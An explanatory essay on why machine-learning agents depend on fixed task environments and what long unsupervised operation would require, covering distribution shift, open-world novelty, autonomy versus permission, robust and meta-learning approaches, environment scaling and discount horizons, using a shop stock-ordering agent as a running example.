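# Why machine-learning systems need fixed task environments, and what long unsupervised operation would require

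## What a fixed task environment is, and what autonomy means here

In machine learning, people build a system by fitting it to data instead of writing out every rule it follows. Nearly all such systems work within limits that a designer chose beforehand. A chess program has a board of 64 squares and a rule for who has won. A medical classifier has a list of diseases to choose from, and a software agent under test has a prepared computer, a written task and a time limit. These limits make training possible because they define what counts as an example and what counts as success. They cause problems when a system runs alone for weeks or months, because the world changes and the limits no longer match it.

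Suppose an agent orders stock for a small shop. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) points out that "agent" has no agreed definition; here it means a system that observes its surroundings and acts towards a goal. Every evening the agent reads the day's sales from the till, opens the supplier's website, fills a basket, works out the tax and places the order. Its designer has treated five things as fixed: the supplier's site, the product list, the tax rules, the owner's goal of full shelves within a weekly budget, and the opening hours, which determine when a driver can deliver. The agent also relies on conditions nobody wrote down, such as a case of crisps holding 24 bags. If the supplier moves to cases of 12, the orders still go through, but the shop gets half as many crisps.

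### Environment, policy and weights

The *task environment* consists of what the agent acts on, the inputs it receives, the actions available to it, the way the world responds and the standard by which someone judges the result. *Intelligent agents*, a set of University of Maryland course slides, describes the task environment of an automated taxi as a performance measure (safety, arrival, profit, legality, comfort), an environment of streets, pedestrians and weather, actuators such as steering and brakes, and sensors. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) represents a task for agents that type commands into a computer terminal as a triple, (I, E, G), where I is the instruction, E the software environment and G a grading script that returns 1 for success. The shop has an I and an E but no test of success as clear as G, and the owner finds out how the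 orders went when a shelf is empty or a bill arrives.

A *policy* is the rule that maps what the agent has observed so far to its next action. In a neural network, the policy comes from the *weights*, a large set of numbers. During *training*, an algorithm adjusts the weights over many examples or trials until the behaviour scores well. *Deployment* is the period of use after training, when operators normally leave the weights unchanged. If the shop agent runs on a large language model, its behaviour also depends on the *harness*, the software around the model that supplies tools, memory, budgets and instructions. *Artificial Id* (Shkolnikov, 2026), a single-author preprint, describes what harness designers usually decide in advance: a schedule for starting runs, an objective, a verifier that tests the result, and rules for retrying and stopping. When the world changes enough to invalidate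 those decisions, someone has to revise them.

An *assumption* is a condition of the environment that the system's success depends on, whether the designer stated it or the system absorbed it in training. *Novelty* is a change that makes such an assumption false. Singh and colleagues define it relative to a particular successful run, which relies on a set of assumptions. A novelty turns E into a new environment E′ in which one of those assumptions no longer holds, while the instruction and the grader stay the same and a solution still exists. Their example is a folder that the agent assumes is writable but that has become read-only. Whether a change is novel therefore depends on how the agent works. A new logo on the supplier's site makes no difference to an agent that orders by product code, but it may stop one that navigates by screenshots.

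### Closed and open worlds

A *closed world* is a setting in which the designer has listed everything relevant. *Open-world Machine Learning* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual closed-world assumption as the combination of a stationary environment and a model that does not change after deployment. *Open-environment Machine Learning* (Zhou, 2022) divides the assumption of a stationary environment into four factors that ordinary studies hold constant. Its main example is a model that uses sensors to monitor a forest for disease. Each factor has a counterpart in the shop.

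| What stays fixed | How it changes in Zhou's examples | How it changes in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| The classes: every possible answer is on a list | An invasive insect brings a disease new to the region | The supplier starts selling refills, which fit no category in the product list |
| The features: every input has the same measurements | Sensor batteries run out, and staff add new sensors | An update to the till drops the column for returned goods |
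| The distribution: all data are independent draws from one source | A model built in summer has to work in every season | A school opens nearby and lunchtime sales double |
| The objective | Accurate monitoring comes first, low energy use later | The owner is saving for a refit and no longer minds a gap on the shelf |

The third row is *distribution shift*, a difference between the data in training and the data in use. Two forms of it behave differently. Write x for an input, say the day's weather and sales, and y for the right order. In covariate shift P(x) changes and P(y|x) does not: there are more hot days than in the training data, but a hot day still calls for the same amount of ice cream. In what Zhou and others call concept drift P(y|x) itself changes, so that the same hot day calls for half as much, because a kiosk has opened across the road. (Despite the name, concept drift can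 happen overnight.)

Zhou argues that generating examples of possible changes in advance and training on them works only when someone knows, or can at least estimate, what will change and how, and that in most practical tasks nobody does.

In the conference talk *AI in Open Worlds*, Dietterich (2024) maps what a designer can miss as a set of nested regions. The outermost is the possible universe, which is presumably unbounded. Inside it is the known universe, which contains what the designer knows about, then the modelled universe, which contains what the system's features can represent, and finally the task. In a narrow system, the modelled universe and the task coincide. Dietterich's group built such a system around 2010, a classifier that identified freshwater invertebrates from photographs so that biologists could judge a stream's health from its mix of species. Entomologists collected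 100 specimens from each of 54 taxa, and accuracy on those taxa was about 90%. But there are some 76,000 species of freshwater insects, and a net also brings up leaves and rubbish. When the group tested whether the system could tell new classes from the 54 familiar ones, the equal error rate was about 20%. This means that, at the setting where the two error rates are equal, the system accepted about one in five unfamiliar specimens as familiar and rejected about one in five familiar ones as new. Dietterich concluded that nobody could use the classifier without first solving that problem.

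Leaves in a net belong to the known universe because the biologists knew about them, even though the classifier could not represent them. Similarly, the shop owner has a bank holiday in the diary, but a simple ordering program has no field for it. An *open world* is a setting in which unlisted things can appear, including things like these and things that nobody involved has thought of.

In Dietterich's account, large language models bring the modelled universe close to the known one, though what they have learned may be unreliable. The training data for a shop agent built on such a model includes plenty of text about bank holidays, but nothing about how many bags this supplier put in a case this morning, and the agent cannot work that out from general knowledge of the retail trade.

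### Autonomy, skill and permission

People use "autonomy" for several different properties. For long unsupervised running the useful one is the length of time and the range of change that a system handles without human repair, where repair includes a developer's overnight update as well as the owner correcting an order by hand. The closest formal treatment comes from control engineering. Antsaklis (2020), in *Autonomy and metrics of autonomy*, calls a system autonomous with respect to a set of goals under a set of uncertainties, if it can reach those goals under those uncertainties without outside intervention. An airport train and a city car both carry people from one place to another. The train runs on rails that passengers almost certainly will not cross, and its main uncertainty is the flow of people through the doors. The car has to deal with pedestrians, weather and drivers who change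 lanes without warning, so reaching the same goal takes more autonomy. (Vehicle engineers make the range explicit in an operational design domain, a statement of the conditions for which they built the system.)

Antsaklis expresses the level of autonomy as the measure of the set of goals multiplied by the measure of the set of uncertainties. Neither factor has an obvious unit in a shop, so the formula is better for ranking systems than for scoring them. Time is not one of the factors, although Antsaklis asks for good performance "for extended periods of time" in the keynote address *Towards Autonomous Intelligent Control Systems*. It enters through the second factor, because more of the possible uncertainties occur during a longer run.

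In the Maryland slides, by contrast, a system is autonomous to the extent that its own experience determines its behaviour, rather than decisions its designer made in advance. By that standard the airport train has hardly any autonomy. Antsaklis deliberately leaves the means out of the definition, which seems the better choice for an owner who is away for a month. That owner cares whether the crisps arrive, and it matters little whether the agent learned something or had wide margins.

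Autonomy in this sense is separate from skill at a task. A ten-hour programming task may be very hard, but it runs in a clean container, a sealed software environment that starts every trial from the same prepared state. No supplier redesigns its site during the trial, no password expires, and the testers throw the container away at the end, mistakes included. Ordering crisps for ten months is easy on almost any given evening, but other people make decisions that affect the work throughout those 7,300 or so hours, and an error in the agent's records from March is still there in June. A high score on the programming task is therefore weak evidence of how well a system would handle the ordering. The same caution applies to the time horizons published by the research organisation METR, which express a task's difficulty as the time a skilled person would need for it and do not measure how long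 a system can stay in service. Lassiter and Bent make a related complaint that a leading set of agent benchmarks measures specific capabilities, such as solving competitive programming problems, rather than the components of properties such as autonomy.

Permission, meaning what an organisation allows an agent to do, is a third thing. In *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), an account from the oil company ExxonMobil, Zheng, Dong and colleagues grade every agent on two five-step scales, one for what it can do and one for what the organisation allows. They rated one of their own agents, which does data engineering, as highly capable but deliberately held it to a lower level of allowed autonomy. How much autonomy to allow depends largely on whether someone can undo the agent's actions. A coding agent's change to a source repository is easy to reverse, but a command to a chemical process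 is not. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) uses "autonomy" for the permission side, the extent to which an agent's designers mean it to operate without the user, and treats it as a design decision that need not track capability. That usage is reasonable for governance, but it is easy to confuse with the engineering one. If an owner goes on holiday and leaves an agent with the company card, the agent has more permission but can cope with no more kinds of change than before. There is also no agreed scale for autonomy, as *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) observes.

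### How long a set of assumptions lasts

The longer an agent runs, the more likely it is that some assumption it needs will stop holding. Suppose the chance of this is 1% in each hour, independent of other hours. The chance that nothing has failed after t hours is then $0.99^t$, which is about 92% over 8 hours, 18% over a week (168 hours) and 0.07% over 30 days (720 hours). The 1% is made up and is probably too high for a corner shop, since it amounts to about seven failures a month. At 0.1% an hour, the 30-day figure rises to 49%, but it falls to about 0.07% after ten months. Dividing a small hourly rate by ten makes the decline take about ten times as long, but the decline is still exponential.

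One way to improve on this is to make the environment more stable. For an even chance of ten months without a single failed assumption, the hourly risk of a failure would have to be about 1 in 10,500. The other way is for the agent to handle failures itself. If it handles a fraction q of them, the hourly risk of needing a person falls to 1% × (1 − q). An even chance of getting through 30 days without help then requires q of about 90%, and a nine-in-ten chance requires about 98.5%. The two parts of the definition of autonomy, length of time and range of change, are therefore linked, because how long an agent can run without help depends on the range of changes it can handle.

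The assumption that changes are independent is weak, because changes share causes. A new tax year can alter the rates, the invoice format, the supplier's prices and the owner's budget in the same week, and Zhou also notes that the four kinds of change often occur simultaneously. If the average risk stays at 1% an hour but the failures cluster, more long runs get through. Suppose half of all shops have a stable supplier, with a risk of 0.2% an hour, and half an unstable one, with a risk of 1.8%. Across all the shops, the share of runs that get through 8 hours is still 92%, but the share that get through 30 days is 12% instead of 0.07%, and nearly all of those are in shops with stable suppliers. Evenly spaced changes let fewer long runs get through. If the supplier alters something exactly every 100 hours, no run lasts longer than 100 hours.

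Clustering therefore makes the headline number look better, but it also makes the bad cases worse. An agent that catches wrong prices by comparing them with last month's invoice loses that check if the invoice format changes on the same day as the price. Combinations also make it impractical to write a response to every contingency in advance. A lecture slide in the University of Washington's *Can autonomous systems be built w/ low cost, robust reactive networks?* gives the example of a seven-year mission with one failure a year, which has $n^7$ likely histories if there are n kinds of failure. With only ten kinds, that is ten million histories.

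### Sudden change and slow drift

Open-world AI is the research field that deals most directly with failed assumptions. Holder, Langley and colleagues (2025), in *Introduction to open-world AI*, define it by sudden, unannounced changes in the environment that degrade an agent's performance because the designers did not anticipate them or the training data did not cover them. To recover, the agent must "detect, characterize and accommodate the novelty with limited time and experience". In the shop, the agent would have to notice that deliveries are short, work out that the case size has changed, and double the number of cases, all within a few orders.

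Holder and colleagues distinguish this from several related problems. An agent with enough time and experience can retrain from scratch or adapt over the long term, and reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) has done well there. Makers of self-driving cars collect data from a whole fleet and send out new versions, but in that case developers do the adapting. Continual learning, which happens during use, usually deals with more gradual change that stays within the system's existing abilities. Demand for oat milk that grows over three years is drift of this kind, and a model refitted each month on recent sales will follow it. Zhou explains that such methods rely on today's data resembling last week's, so that a learner can weight recent examples more heavily and discard old ones. That assumption fails after an overnight change, because last week's data no longer describe current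 conditions.

The boundary depends as much on how quickly someone can repair the system as on how quickly its environment changes. If a supplier redesigns its site, the disruption is minor when a developer checks the system every morning, but serious when the next check is months away. *Characterizing Robustness of Strategies to Novelty in Zero-Sum Open Worlds* (2026) takes the extreme case and treats its game-playing agents as immutable, because updating a system in the field may be impossible or too slow.

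Much of the evidence behind Holder and colleagues' definition comes from SAIL-ON, a programme that the US defence research agency DARPA ran from 2019 to 2023. The programme kept the teams that invented the novelties apart from the teams that built the agents, so that the changes would be surprises. Holder and colleagues illustrate the range of possible changes with chess: the opponent tries a new opening, rooks and bishops swap starting squares, every piece slides forward one square every three turns, or a player wins by capturing one piece of each type. The main measure of recovery was the adaptive agent's performance after the change divided by an ordinary baseline agent's performance before it. If the ordinary shop agent got 90% of orders right before the case size changed, and the adaptive one gets 72% right afterwards, the ratio is 0.8. The evaluators also computed this ratio over just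 the first tenth of the trials after the change, which rewards quick recovery.

The results complicate the definition somewhat. Holder and colleagues report that agents' performance after a change did not depend directly on detecting it accurately, and that being able to characterise a novelty did not significantly help them adapt to it. Some agents never adapted and still did well because their method did not rely on what had changed. A shop agent that counts the bags on the shelf each evening and reorders the shortfall will recover from the change in case size within a few days, without detecting that the cases are smaller.

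## How training builds in the assumption that the world stays the same

The shop agent that counts bags and reorders the shortfall still works when cases get smaller because its designer happened to choose a rule that doesn't depend on case size. In machine learning, a training procedure produces the rule, and that procedure assumes at several points that the world will be the same in use as it was in training.

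### Past cases and future cases

In *supervised learning*, an algorithm fits a model to examples that come with the right answers. Say the shop's owner has records of several thousand evenings, each with an input x (the day's sales, the weather, the weekday) and the order y that turned out to be right. A loss function ℓ scores the model's answers, for instance 0 for a right order and 1 for a wrong one. The algorithm looks for a model f with a low average loss on most of the evenings. The developer then measures its average loss on m other evenings that played no part in training:

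$$\hat{R}(f)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\ell(f(x_i),y_i)$$

The owner cares about a different quantity, R(f), which is the loss to expect on evenings still to come. If past and future evenings are independent draws from one distribution, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality connects the two:

$$P\big(|\hat{R}(f)-R(f)|>\varepsilon\big)\le 2e^{-2m\varepsilon^2}$$

With 1,000 test evenings, the chance that the measured error rate differs from the true rate by more than five percentage points is at most about 1.3%. This strong guarantee holds only if the evenings the model faces later are like the test evenings. Suppose the model got 4% of test orders wrong, and the supplier then halves the size of a case of crisps. The developer's report would still show 4%, but every order for crisps would be too small. Testing on another thousand evenings from before the change would only give a more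 precise estimate of the model's old error rate.

Common testing practice makes it easy to miss that a model depends on the world staying the same. Developers often shuffle their records before dividing them into training and test sets, so both sets come from the same months and resemble each other. Reserving the most recent months for testing makes the test harder, but it covers only changes that have already happened.

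### The parts of a Markov decision process

An ordering agent also affects what it meets next, since tonight's order determines tomorrow's stock. In *reinforcement learning* an agent acts, collects rewards and adjusts its policy to collect more. The standard model of its world is the *Markov decision process*, a tuple (S, A, T, R, γ):

- S is the set of states. In the shop, a state consists of the bags on the shelf, the orders on their way, the money left in the week's budget and the day of the week.
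- A is the set of actions, here the number of cases of each product to order.
- T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that state s′ follows when the agent takes action a in state s. Customers' habits, the reliability of the driver and the size of a case all enter here.
- R(s, a, s′) is the reward, perhaps the profit on the day's sales minus a penalty for an empty shelf.
- γ, the discount factor, reduces the weight of later rewards. The next section deals with it.

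*Open-Ended Multi-Agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-Modal LLMs* (Pantè, Fanti and Capobianco, 2026) notes that the model assumes all of these components are stationary while the agent interacts with them. Sales can still vary unpredictably from day to day under this assumption, as long as their probabilities stay the same. A change in case size, however, breaks it. Suppose there are 30 bags on the shelf one evening, the agent orders one case, and 24 bags sell before the next evening. With the old 24-bag cases, the shelf is back at 30, but with the new 12-bag cases, it is at 18. The state and the action were the same, so T has changed.

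A designer can close this gap by making case size part of the state. The process is then stationary again, because one T covers both sizes. But the designer has to think of case size first, and the agent has to meet small cases during training. *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning* (Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues, 2025) argues that nearly all extensions of the Markov decision process share this weakness. Some allow hidden states and others let transition probabilities vary within stated bounds, but all of them need a researcher to quantify how the future may differ.

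Training works much the same way for agents built on language models. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) define a task by its instructions, states, actions, observations, deterministic transition function and reward. The state is the record of everything the agent has done and seen so far. They also cap each training attempt at 10 turns for a simulated shopping site and 30 for a simulated household.

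### Why developers want environments they can replay

The training algorithm gives developers a practical reason to keep the environment the same. Xi and colleagues use GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same task, and they sample eight attempts each time. If three succeed, the average reward is 0.375. The algorithm then makes the actions in those three attempts more likely, because they scored above average, and the actions in the other five less likely. The comparison is only fair if all eight attempts started in the same state and followed the same rules. If the supplier's site had been down during the five failed attempts, the algorithm would have made good actions less likely.

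Developers therefore look for environments they can copy and reset. Copying lets them run many attempts in parallel, and resetting lets each attempt start from the same state. They also want a program to score the attempts, since nobody can grade thousands of them by hand.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) argues in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* that people have paid too much attention to whether a task can be scored and too little to whether it can be copied. He says a domain has to be "grindable" as well as verifiable, meaning that developers can run many attempts against a deterministic simulator. Programming is grindable because a developer can remove a feature from a software project, make a thousand identical containers and set an agent to work in each. Computer use, in which an agent operates websites and applications as a person would, is harder to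 practise this way. It is easy to check whether the agent ordered an item, but Patel found in June 2026 that progress had been much slower than in programming and mathematics. A thousand agents cannot practise the same checkout on Amazon, because Amazon would detect and block them. Developers can build clones of popular sites instead, but Patel describes this as labour-intensive for now.

His evidence is suggestive at best. He mentions two other possible causes, which are that models' early training includes less high-quality visual data and that video fills their working memory faster than text. He also expects computer use to improve quickly once AI systems can write the clones. His larger claim is about work that no clone can capture, such as building a business or winning a court case, where the result may take years and nobody can rerun events with one action changed. This claim depends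 on how many attempts a model needs to learn something, since replay would matter much less if a few were enough.

Cloning also affects long unsupervised operation, because a clone of the supplier's site reproduces only one version of it. An agent can make thousands of attempts on the clone and never see the redesign that the supplier will introduce next spring, and it gets no reward for checking whether the site has changed.

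### More data, random variation and worst cases

More data makes it more likely that training includes an unusual situation, and Lehman and colleagues acknowledge how much this approach has achieved. They also warn that harder optimisation can make a system more fragile outside its training conditions, because the system comes to rely on those conditions. An aircraft that carries just enough fuel for its route does slightly better on ordinary days but much worse when something unexpected happens. In the shop, keeping 40 spare bags in the back room costs money every week. If no delivery ever fails in training, the bags never pay for themselves, so the agent will learn to do without them.

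*Domain randomisation* varies the simulator from one attempt to the next. The shop's developer might draw the case size at random from 12, 18, 24 and 36, and delay deliveries by up to three days. An agent trained this way has good reason to check how many bags arrived. It has had no practice with a supplier that starts asking for a code sent to the owner's phone, because the developer did not think of that. This is the limit that Zhou pointed out for examples generated in advance, and Lehman and colleagues see it in *robust reinforcement learning* as well. There the designer specifies a set U of possible transition rules and looks for the policy π with the best result under the worst rule in the set:

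$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{T\in U}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi,T}[\text{total reward}]$$

Suppose a case holds either 24 bags (large) or 12 (small). Ordering one case earns the shop £12 if cases are large and £4 if they are small. Ordering two earns £9 if they are large, because some bags go stale, and £10 if they are small. An agent that is 90% sure cases are large expects £11.20 from ordering one and £9.10 from ordering two, so it orders one. An agent that considers only the worst outcome of each order orders two, because the least it can earn is £9 with two cases and £4 with one.

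A conventional Bayesian agent assigns probabilities to a list of possible worlds, and its strongest guarantees require the true world to be on the list. If it is not, the agent can become confident and wrong. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) builds on a theory designed to represent uncertainty that nobody has quantified. An infra-Bayesian agent can keep some hypotheses without assigning them relative probabilities, and it chooses the action whose lowest expected value is highest. In the paper's experiments, it had lower worst-case regret (shortfall from the best possible policy) than classical agents. These experiments are a proof of concept on small problems with no changing state and a finite list of outcomes.

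A person still has to decide which worlds go into the set. If the supplier moves to cases of six, the £9 guarantee no longer applies. Including every imaginable world would not help, because any order the agent could place would be ruined in at least one of them, and a worst-case rule would then give no reason to prefer one order to another.

### From a distribution of cases to a distribution of tasks

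*Meta-learning*, the most ambitious of the usual remedies, trains a system on many different tasks so that it can learn a new one from a few examples. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (Goddard, Smith and colleagues, 2025) studies a version simple enough to analyse completely. Each task is a list of ten weights, w, and each example pairs ten random numbers, x, with the answer y = w·x. For instance, x could be ten facts about a day, w how strongly each fact affects sales in a particular shop, and y the shop's sales that day. The model, a small transformer (the type of network behind current language models), sees 49 worked examples from one shop and then predicts the fiftieth answer. It does this by *in-context learning*, which means that the examples in its input change its behaviour without changing the network's own weights.

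A model trained on one shop relies on that shop's future days resembling its past days. The transformer does not need that assumption, because it can work out a new shop's w from the examples. It relies instead on the new shop resembling the shops the developer chose for its training set. Pantè and colleagues generalize this by replacing the single decision process with a distribution over a set Θ of decision processes. In what they call open-ended reinforcement learning, the developer knows Θ but not the distribution.

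Goddard and colleagues measured how much this matters by restricting the training tasks. Each task's list of ten weights has length 1 as a vector, so each task is a point on a sphere in ten dimensions. The training tasks came only from a cap around one pole. When the cap reached less than about 120° from the pole, the models did well on new tasks inside it and badly on tasks outside it. Beyond about 120°, they did well everywhere, including near the opposite pole, where they had never trained. A 120° cap covers about 94% of the sphere's surface in ten dimensions and 75% in three dimensions, where the threshold was about the same. The number of tasks also mattered. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) found the same general pattern in several settings, with transformers moving from memorising to generalising as the tasks became more varied.

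The training objective did not reward this wider ability. Goddard and colleagues show that the ideal Bayesian solution for a restricted cap can never leave the cap, and that its best available answer to a task outside is the nearest point inside. The transformers generalised because they did not reach that ideal. Lehman and colleagues similarly argue that, in meta-learning generally, an optimal agent only has to identify which familiar type of task it faces and carry out a solution it already has. They are right about what the objective rewards, but the experiment shows that a trained network can do more.

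How far a transformer generalises depends on the kind of change. Every task in Goddard and colleagues' main experiment was linear. They cite other work in which transformers largely failed when the rule connecting examples to answers changed between training and use, even after varied training.

### Knightian uncertainty and the unfamiliar mushroom

Lehman and colleagues argue that all these methods leave out *Knightian uncertainty*, which concerns outcomes that nobody has listed, let alone given odds. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished this kind of uncertainty from risk, which people can measure. A casino faces risk, because it knows the odds on every spin. Lehman and colleagues argue that standard machine learning rules out Knightian uncertainty by definition, because the formal problem is defined so that the world in use is the same as the world in training.

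Their example is an agent that has learned from cap size and thickness which mushrooms are safe to eat. It comes across an unanticipated species with measurements similar to those of known edible mushrooms. If every mushroom came from the same mixture as the training data, eating it would be reasonable. In an open world, the sensible choice is to leave it alone, because it is new and a mistake could be fatal. The network's boundary between edible and deadly doesn't account for this risk. A detector for unfamiliar inputs might help, but it could miss this species, which differs from the known ones in ways that cap size and thickness don't capture. Detection also leaves open what to do next. An agent loses little by walking past a mushroom, but a shop agent that refuses to use a redesigned website fails to restock the shelves.

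Many people doubt that Knightian uncertainty is a separate kind of uncertainty. Lehman and colleagues quote the economist Milton Friedman, who held that we may treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event. In *communicating effectively under knightian norms*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one commenter prefers to call it "model error", the possibility that one's model is wrong, which can be given a probability like anything else. The mushroom decision can be made this way. If the agent assigns a 1% chance to the classifier being fatally wrong, and death is a thousand times as bad as a meal is good, then eating has an expected value of 0.99 − 10, or about −9, and the agent should not eat the mushroom.

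This objection to the example is fair, but the designer's problem remains. Training on known species doesn't provide the 1% or the range of actions to take when the model is wrong, so a person has to supply both. Lehman and colleagues' claim is also somewhat too broad, because the worst-case methods work without probabilities. It fits the formalisms behind most deployed systems better than it fits the mathematics as a whole.

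### Whether enough variety solves the problem

The best counterargument is that a designer need not foresee a change exactly. If training covers thousands of different environments, most changes in use will resemble something in the training, and the system may also learn the general skill of working out unfamiliar rules. Patel describes this as the main bet of the AI laboratories. Its supporters point out that larger training runs solved supposedly fundamental problems in language processing. Lehman and colleagues themselves grant that models trained on much of the internet are useful in many open-world situations, and people now use one general model for many tasks it was not separately trained for. Some examples of failure are also out of date. In January 2025 Lehman and colleagues cited the ARC puzzles, which test skills that have little support in training data, as a test that language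 models had failed until recently. In *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026), the ARC Prize Foundation verified a score of 97.5% on the first version of the test.

Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026) make the most careful version of this reply in *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents*. They distinguish adding attempts, adding tasks and adding environments. For the shop agent, more attempts would mean more evenings of ordinary ordering, and more tasks might include a Christmas order or a smaller budget. More environments would mean other suppliers' sites, with different buttons, rules and error messages. They argue that only adding environments teaches an agent to adapt, because no single fixed strategy works in all of them and the agent has to discover each site's rules by using it.

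Experiments give this some support. *Agent-World* (2026) raised the number of training environments from none to 1,978, and the average score on four test domains rose from 18.4% to 38.5%. On web search it rose from 7% to 47%. Scores rose fastest over the first 500 or so environments. *PhantomEnvironments* (2026) trained agents to search for facts about an invented world. The agents did about as well in new invented worlds that shared no facts with the training data, including one ten times larger, so they had learned how to search, not just memorised facts. But the new worlds posed the same kind of search problem. *EnvScaler* (2026) used programs to build its tool environments. Training on worked examples from them added an average of 11.57 points on one benchmark but only 4.29 on another. In *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026), training on four kinds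 of synthetic programming exercise improved results on mathematics tests more than training on a larger set of real programming problems did.

Xi and colleagues studied the opposite extreme, training in a single environment. They used models with 3 billion and 7 billion weights, and five environments: a shopping site, question answering with a search engine, a crafting game, a household and a grid world. The table gives the change in score from the untrained model, in percentage points.

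| Training environment | 3B, same environment | 3B, average of the other four | 7B, same environment | 7B, average of the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping site | +72.6 | +6.3 | +57.9 | +4.8 |
| Search | +18.1 | +4.7 | +14.9 | +5.9 |
| Crafting game | +59.4 | −0.7 | +47.3 | +6.7 |
| Household | +78.6 | +4.9 | +65.4 | +3.1 |
| Grid world | +24.7 | +1.4 | +21.8 | −3.2 |

Across the ten runs, the average gain was about 46 points in the training environment and a little over 3 elsewhere. The larger model's score on the shopping site fell from 28.6 to 10.3 after training in the grid world. These models are small by 2026 standards. Xi and colleagues also found that training on a mixture of environments gave a better overall balance. Their results are compatible with *Agent-World*'s. Practice in one environment transfers poorly, and variety helps. Neither result establishes how an agent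 trained in many varied environments would cope with a kind of change that none of them included.

An experiment could test that. Researchers would train a series of models, each on more environments than the last, and test every model on both the kinds of changes that occur in training and kinds that do not. If variety is enough, the gap between the two scores should nearly disappear as the number of environments grows. If Lehman and colleagues are right, a gap should remain. The people who invent the second set of changes should work separately from those who build the agents, as in DARPA's SAIL-ON programme. Each change should arrive unannounced in the middle of a run, because an agent could take a new environment at the start of a trial as a hint that the rules may be different. Each invented change can be used for only one round of testing, because developers can add it to the next training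 set.

The results should include the worst outcomes as well as the average. Lehman and colleagues compare two taxis that both average 40 minutes, but one varies by 5 minutes either way and the other by 20. Both get the same score if only the average counts, but the difference matters to a passenger with a train to catch.

Even a well-run experiment of this kind tests only a sample of the changes its designers could think of. Its average score therefore predicts performance in use only if real changes come from the same distribution, which is the assumption being tested. Researchers would also need to check records from deployed systems to see, for each case where a person had to step in, whether the training environments had contained anything similar.

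## How the training objective sets the span of time that counts

An agent can do well for a month and badly over a year even if its environment never changes, because the training objective may give results in the distant future little or no weight. The *temporal scope* of a system is the span of time its designer sets for it, and it covers two lengths. The *planning horizon* is how far ahead consequences still affect the system's choices, and the *deployment duration* is how long the system runs in use. A shop agent with a planning horizon of one week can run for ten years, but only consequences within the next week will affect each decision. The operator chooses the deployment duration, while the planning horizon comes from training, where designers have several ways to set it.

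### Discounting

The usual objective in reinforcement learning is the expected *return*, a sum in which later rewards count for less:

$$G=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}R_{t+1}=R_1+\gamma R_2+\gamma^2R_3+\dots$$

The discount factor γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1, gives a reward t steps away a weight of γ^t. These weights add up to 1/(1−γ), which researchers call the *effective horizon*. With γ = 0.99, the effective horizon is 100 steps, and a reward 69 steps away has about half the weight of an immediate one. An agent that maximises the discounted sum of rewards with this γ makes the same choices as one that counts all rewards equally but faces a 1% chance at every step that the task ends.

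How long 100 steps last depends on how often the agent acts. The shop agent places one order an evening, so its effective horizon is more than three months, and a reward a year away still has a weight of 2.6%. If the designer instead trains an agent that chooses one mouse click a second, and keeps γ = 0.99, the effective horizon is 100 seconds. A reward an hour away then has a weight of 0.99^3600, or about 2×10⁻¹⁶. A loss of £1 million counts for less than an immediate loss of £1 if it is more than about 23 minutes away, and by the time it counts for more, the agent might be unable to prevent it.

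*Reward Centering* (Naik, Wan and colleagues, 2024) treats the discount factor, γ, as a setting of the algorithm, not part of the problem. That fits the shop, where the owner never said that next year matters less than this week. Designers discount partly because an endless sum of rewards could otherwise be infinite, and partly because a short horizon is easier to learn. The formula also allows a long horizon. For the clicking agent to give a reward one year away half the weight of an immediate one, γ must be about 0.999999978.

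### Why long horizons are slow and noisy to learn

Many algorithms learn the *value* of each state, meaning the expected return from there onwards, and choose actions that lead to states with higher values. Naik and colleagues show what happens to these values as γ approaches 1. For a given policy, the value of a state s splits into parts:

$$v(s)=\frac{r}{1-\gamma}+\tilde v(s)+e(s)$$

Here r is the average reward per step, which is the same for every state, ṽ(s) is how much better or worse than average it is to start from s, and e(s) is an error that approaches 0 as γ approaches 1. Only the differences between states matter for choosing an action. In their example, a process cycles through three states and receives a reward of 3 on one of the three moves, so r is 1. With γ = 0.8 the values are 6.15, 3.93 and 4.92. With γ = 0.99 they are 101.01, 98.99 and 99.99. The gap between the best and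 worst state is about 2 in both cases, but with γ = 0.99 the algorithm has to estimate it from values near 100.

With the one-year discount factor, the values in this example would be about 45 million, and the gap between them would still be about 2. In the 32-bit format that neural networks commonly use, neighbouring numbers of that size are 4 apart, so the network could not store the difference. Random variation in the rewards would also make the gap harder to detect. If each reward varies at random with a standard deviation of 1, the return has a standard deviation of about 7 at γ = 0.99 and about 4,800 at the one-year setting. The agent would need a huge number of complete runs to average out that variation.

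Algorithms can avoid waiting for complete runs by *bootstrapping*, which means using their own estimate of the next state's value in place of the rewards still to come. An error in one state's estimate then passes back into the estimates for the states before it. Park, Frans and colleagues (*Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, 2025) tested the effect of this on an artificial combination-lock task, in which one wrong action sends the agent back to the start. They compared an algorithm that bootstraps after every step with one that bootstraps after every 64 steps. As the lock grew from 256 to 4,096 states, the one-step version's performance fell faster.

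Park and colleagues also trained four standard methods on recorded data from four difficult simulated robot tasks, with up to a billion recorded steps per task. All four methods failed completely at the hardest task, which involved moving eight cubes. Using a network up to 35 times larger did not solve the problem, but methods that shortened the chain of estimates did much better. These results make it less likely that more data alone will provide a long horizon, although the experiments only tested learning from a fixed set of recordings, and other kinds of reinforcement learning may not have the same difficulty.

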